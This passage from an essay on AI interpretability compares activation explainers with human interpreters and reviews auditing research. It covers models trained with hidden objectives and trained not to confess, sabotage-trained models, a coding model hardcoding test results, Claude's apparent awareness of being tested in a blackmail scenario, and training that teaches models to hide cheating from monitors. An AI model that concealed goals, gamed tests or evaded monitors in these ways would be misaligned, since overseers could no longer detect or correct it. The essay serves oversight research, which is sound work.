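How serious each error is depends on the reader. A researcher studying how models represent recipes might call the omission minor and the butter major. Lost qualifiers can be serious in medicine too. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026) cites the difference between "intermittent" and "constant" symptoms as an example of a small inaccuracy that can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

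MQM doesn't transfer completely to explanations of activations. Reviewers usually divide the penalty by the number of words to compare long and short texts, but an activation has no word count. More seriously, a reviewer of translations knows both languages, whereas the example assumes that experiments have established what the activation represents. Researchers can know this in artificial cases, such as Dingeto's stories generated from templates. For ordinary activations, they can usually check only a few facts they thought of in advance.

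### From duties to requirements

**Render everything.** No readable explanation can do this. People can follow speech as it comes, but even the graph for the short Dallas sentence began with over a thousand features. A realistic requirement is that an explanation report how much of the computation it leaves out. Attribution graphs partly do this, because their error terms show how much the features fail to capture. But the graphs don't explain the attention weights, and the completeness score doesn't measure that gap. NLA descriptions don't report how much they leave out, though researchers can use simple classifiers to look for particular omissions, as Denamganaï did with the hint in the prompt.

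**An explanation should add nothing.** Each claim needs its own evidence, because a text can score well as a whole and still contain invented details. Editing one claim at a time, as Dingeto did, is a start. The medical draft also requires interpreters to make clear when they are speaking for themselves. Researchers could do the same by separating their results from their interpretation. In the rabbit experiment, for example, they could report the edit's effect on the rhyme separately from the claim that Claude was planning the rhyme.

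An interpreter must not change what a witness says or how the witness says it, even to correct a mistake. Likewise, an explainer must not correct a model. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, the explanation has to report Sydney. This may be harder than it seems for an explainer that is itself a language model and has learned that the capital is Canberra.

An explanation should also preserve a model's uncertainty, as an interpreter preserves a witness's hesitation. "The model answers Austin" leaves out how much probability Gemma-2-2B gave to other answers. A circuit that omits the attention heads that lower the correct name's score also makes the model look more certain than it is. An auditor should therefore ask for the circuit–model distance, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model's behavior, and not the circuit performance ratio, which rewards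 circuits for favoring the correct answer.

**Correct errors.** This duty falls mainly on people and institutions. Gao and Gao, for example, disclosed that they had mixed up prompts in an early version of their study. But a corrected version on a website may come too late if an overseer has already acted on the explanation. In the murder trial, the correction went into the same record as the mistake. Developers could similarly record who receives each explanation and notify those people of any errors found later.

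The rules would require an explainer to say when it is unsure. An NLA writes several passages about any activation it receives, whether or not it can read that activation well. Developers could withhold descriptions that reconstruct the activation badly, but a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the details are correct. An explainer could instead mark claims that don't recur at neighbouring tokens as tentative, which would be better than presenting every claim with equal confidence.

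Interpreters should also disclose when they are working from someone else's version. In relay interpreting, one interpreter might turn Urdu into English for a colleague who then turns the English into French. ISO accepts this where few or no qualified interpreters are available. Tracing a transcoder's features is similar, because the researchers describe an imitation of the network. They do so for a similar reason, since nobody can easily understand the original network directly. But they should tell the overseer that their explanation describes an imitation, and which parts of it they tested on the original. An explanation in terms of the network's own neurons avoids this particular intermediate step.

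### An explainer related to the witness

The UNC School of Government's guidance for North Carolina courts rules out children, relatives and anyone else with an interest in the outcome as interpreters. It is unclear whether Anthropic's NLAs would satisfy such a rule, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model they explain.

A defendant's brother may want to protect him, but copying a network doesn't by itself create a similar motive. The NLA's training rewards reconstruction, not protection, and none of the NLA experiments discussed above shows a verbalizer concealing information to protect the original network. The copy also has the advantage of starting with the machinery for processing these activations, just as a brother may be the only person in court who understands the family's dialect.

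A copy could inherit whatever makes the original hard to trust. If a model has learned not to mention a certain goal, its copy might not mention it either, unless further training removes the habit. The copy could also share the original's mistakes about the world and so fail to notice them. The risk is greatest when the question is whether the original is hiding something.

The codes have different rules for conflicts of interest. Federal courts exclude the interpreter. Under the medical draft, the interpreter should withdraw, but continue as impartially as possible if nobody else is available. The medical rule seems reasonable for exploratory work, such as finding out why Claude answered in Russian, because researchers can confirm the result from other evidence. If an overseer has to decide whether a model is deceiving its developers, the court rule is safer, and an explainer built from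 the same model shouldn't supply the decisive evidence.

In either case, developers could easily disclose which model the explainer came from, what its training rewarded and who wrote its first examples. An independent reconstructor can expose private codes but would not remove this conflict, because the verbalizer would still be a copy. Researchers could try training a verbalizer from an unrelated model and comparing its descriptions with the copy's, which would resemble consulting the second interpreter in the murder trial.

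A developer that sells a model and also explains its internals has a clearer conflict of interest, because it benefits from a reassuring explanation whatever the explainer's origin. AUSIT's rule explicitly covers conflicts that affect an interpreter's employer. Disclosure helps here too, but outside checks help more, and they require access. Dingeto and Denamganaï could audit NLAs for Qwen and Gemma because those NLAs were publicly available.

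### Duties that do not carry over

Interpreters speak in the first person, so they translate a speaker's "I saw him" as "I saw him". If an explainer did the same and wrote "I am thinking of Texas", its description would look like the model's own report. Interpreters must also keep what they hear confidential, but an explanation is meant to disclose what is inside the network, so only the user's private text still needs protection.

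Under the Delaware guidance, an interpreter should put the listener on an equal footing with an average layperson who understands English. No layperson understands activations, so there is no one to serve as the equivalent standard. Impartiality between speaker and listener also means much less here, because the explainer owes the loyalty that Nord described to the people who read the explanation and those affected by it.

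Federal interpreters must render testimony "without explanation". They don't need to explain an unclear answer because a lawyer can ask the witness another question. Researchers can question a language model too, but its reply is another output they have to explain.

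## Do faithful explanations help the people who oversee AI systems?

People who oversee AI systems read explanations to make decisions, and the kind of faithfulness they need depends on the decision.

An overseer predicting what a model will do on new inputs needs an explanation that is behaviourally faithful on those inputs. An auditor looking for a hidden objective mainly needs the explanation to include it. False leads waste time, but the auditor can often check them by questioning the model. An engineer tracing a fault needs mechanistic faithfulness about its cause and can tolerate errors elsewhere. Deciding whether to deploy a model is the most demanding task. The explanation must be complete as well as mechanistically faithful, because one dangerous mechanism it omits could matter more than everything it includes.

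### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran the best-known one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

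*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from interpretability tools and how much from reading the data.

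Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can play many times with different tools. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list its odd habits. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. One of those tools, a sparse autoencoder, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model.

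The NLA had never been trained on the documents about the Oxford study, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study. The name may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular activation represents. It matters much less to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, who has learned something true about the model either way. For that auditor, starting the verbalizer as a copy of the model is an advantage.

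The NLA's advantage also depended on which layer it was trained on and what data the auditors could search. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The team also had reasons for changing the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, but the change may have favoured the NLA.

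A win rate of 15% is useful to an auditor who can try repeatedly, but one failed audit provides little reassurance. Even if the audits were independent, an auditor would need 15 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, and someone would then have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

### Fifty-six models to audit

Because one model is a narrow basis for judging a tool, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, and trained it in four ways for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

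The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. The tool used another language model to write many different passages for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

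Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, and there the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code, even though the features pointed to competitive programming. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides relevant evidence but doesn't improve the auditor's conclusion.

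The results of other audits also depend on what the researchers planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. All three tools that use the models' internals helped to uncover racial bias, but for age bias, steering lowered the recovery score by 0.21. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed most of the words that models had been trained to keep secret. On models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the method did better than one based only on outputs, but not as well as the best methods for comparing models.

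### Tracing a fault to its cause

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian, a fault that nobody had planted. The NLA's descriptions helped the team trace it to half-translated training examples. The team also examined similar switches into Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case the descriptions mentioned the coming language long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model still replied in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", so that word was not the cause.

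The descriptions only had to be right about which language the model was representing, because an engineer could answer the remaining questions from the training data. Engineers can use an unreliable tool this way as long as its suggestions are easy to check.

It is less clear whether the team needed the tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked each for its five best hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked it first in 3 and among its top three in 6. The people who wrote the description already knew the answer, which might have influenced what they included. Still, a hypothesis that a model can guess from the behaviour alone is weak evidence for the value of reading activations.

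### Predicting what a model will do

Studies with people give little reason to assume that explanations help them predict a model's behavior. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation for classifiers of text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. The explanations concerned the models' inputs and decisions, not their circuits or activations.

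Karvonen and colleagues tested newer tools, using language models in place of people. One of their examples was a short program that defines a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma-3-27B answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the highest is 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They concluded that the original names had caused the mistakes.

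The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. Claude always saw the conversation and sometimes could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, across a range of settings, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of these differences was statistically significant. Two other companies' models did no better with the tools.

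The tools' outputs usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's outputs included that link in only 0.6% of cases. A description can be accurate about what a model represents and still lack the information needed to predict what the model will do.

Karvonen and colleagues think this also explains why similar tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. When an ordinary prompt causes unexpected behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which part matters.

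In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether faithfulness itself helps an overseer. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each following a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third to give a false rule based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

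| What the model learned to give | Agent's accuracy from decisions alone | Accuracy with the model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Its real rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| No explanation | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Faithful explanations clearly helped. The harm from false ones is within the margin of error, which is about 2 percentage points for each figure. But the agents mentioned facts from the false rules more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%), so the false explanations misled them to some extent.

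Zhong and colleagues also gave agents the output of tools that read the models' internals. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributes to the decision, raised accuracy by 4.7 points for models without explanations and by 3.7 for models with false ones. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy. Relevance patching scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the rule, but sparse autoencoder scores hardly did, so the latter gave agents little help in deciding which facts to use.

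An overseer who knows exactly what to look for may not need an explanation. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. Linear probes on the raw activations worked well even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where classifiers restricted to a small number of sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse. Denamganaï's probe for the effect of a hint likewise did better than the text produced by an NLA or an activation oracle.

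Probes also take little compute, whereas an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. But a probe needs training examples with known answers, so it can't find a problem nobody has thought of.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it would do serious harm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-deployment auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

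These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test can't show that the procedure would catch one that had. Two harmless models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The auditor knows this, whereas a developer assessing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

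Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. One such failure would be a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

### Does Claude believe it is being tested?

A model is evaluation-aware if it can tell that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

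To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe Claude's activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports that 16% of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website.

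Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these rates only for comparisons. The rates don't measure how often Claude believes it is being tested. If the NLA wrongly mentioned an evaluation at one token in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less than Claude expressed openly, because the suspicion took up a small part of a long response.

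Nobody can observe directly what Claude believes, so the team checked whether the measure rises and falls when the belief should. They made three manipulations:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested.
- They added to Claude's activations, or subtracted from them, a direction calculated from the difference between a prompt stating that Claude was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six tests they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
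- They made prompts more realistic. For instance, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across eleven tests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but deny that these results show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented how artificial a prompt seems, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all three manipulations in the same way as such a belief.

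One detail of the results supports them. The measure flagged 2 of 50 real sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Claude was thinking about tests because its user was, so the flags don't show that it believed it was being tested. Two sessions are not much evidence, but they show how to distinguish the explanations. Researchers could compare real conversations that resemble tests with disguised tests that don't, and independently vary whether Claude has good reason to believe the situation is real.

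If a state that responds to artificial prompts makes Claude behave better, test results will be too optimistic whether or not the state is a belief. But the distinction matters when a developer wants to fix the problem. More natural prompts would help if Claude responds to formatting, but not if it can infer from the situation that nobody would really give it such an opportunity. A developer who mistook the state for a belief might also take a low reading as proof that Claude considered the situation real.

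### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can make an overseer more confident but no more accurate. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who hear that an NLA reads a model's thoughts will treat its text as testimony and the absence of anything alarming as proof that nothing is wrong.

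Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bad explanation does less harm to a weak predictor, whose own guesses are already poor. Such explanations might mislead skilled human auditors for the same reason, though this experiment didn't include any.

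### When explanations become a training target

Training can make explanations more useful if it rewards them for matching measured results. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. Both improved substantially and came close to the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. But in a separate comparison, one model predicted another as well as the other predicted itself when both were trained on the same information. The training seems to have taught general facts about behaviour, with no sign that the models were observing their own internal steps.

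Training that rewards explanations for looking harmless is more dangerous. In an October 2026 paper, Denamganaï discusses a result by Anwar and others. Under idealised assumptions, training multiplies the rate at which a model expresses a belief in its written reasoning by some factor, without changing the belief. In an invented example, a model suspects a test in 40% of cases and mentions it in half of those, so an overseer sees the suspicion in 20%. If training divides the rate of mentions by ten, the overseer sees it in 2% and may conclude that the problem has nearly disappeared, although the model still suspects a test in 40% of cases.

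In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Unlike written reasoning, an NLA description can't influence the answer, because a separate model writes it afterwards. But a developer who rewarded a model for having harmless descriptions could still teach it to represent the same things in ways that the NLA fails to describe. None of these studies has tested this. NLAs currently take too much compute to run on every token during training, which limits the risk. Developers could also create the problem more gradually, by repeatedly changing the training and keeping whichever version of the model has the lowest measured awareness. To guard against this, they could reserve some tools for the final audit and never use the results to choose between versions.

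### Do higher faithfulness scores make overseers more accurate?

None of these studies shows that faithful explanations help the people who oversee AI systems. Zhong and colleagues show that a true rule helps an AI agent more than a false one, but they did not compare explanations that scored higher and lower on a test of faithfulness. Their explanations also stated what the models had learned to do, without describing the internal steps.

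Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked a score for how well their NLAs reconstructed activations, and found that the NLAs' descriptions became more informative as the score improved. But training also changed the text in other ways, so better reconstruction may not have been the cause. The score was also a poor guide when comparing models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the team's five tests of how informative the descriptions were. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

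A study to test whether faithful explanations help overseers would give them explanations of the same model that have different faithfulness scores but similar length, fluency and apparent confidence. It would vary behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness separately, because a single score couldn't show which one helped. Some overseers would get no explanation, and others would get one written for a different case, to check whether having any explanation to read changes their decisions.

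The overseers would also need realistic decisions with known answers, including harmless models that they should approve. Researchers would record the overseers' confidence as well as their accuracy. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct would take about 350 independent decisions in each group. AI auditors could make that many decisions cheaply, but people would also have to take part if the results are meant to guide human regulators.
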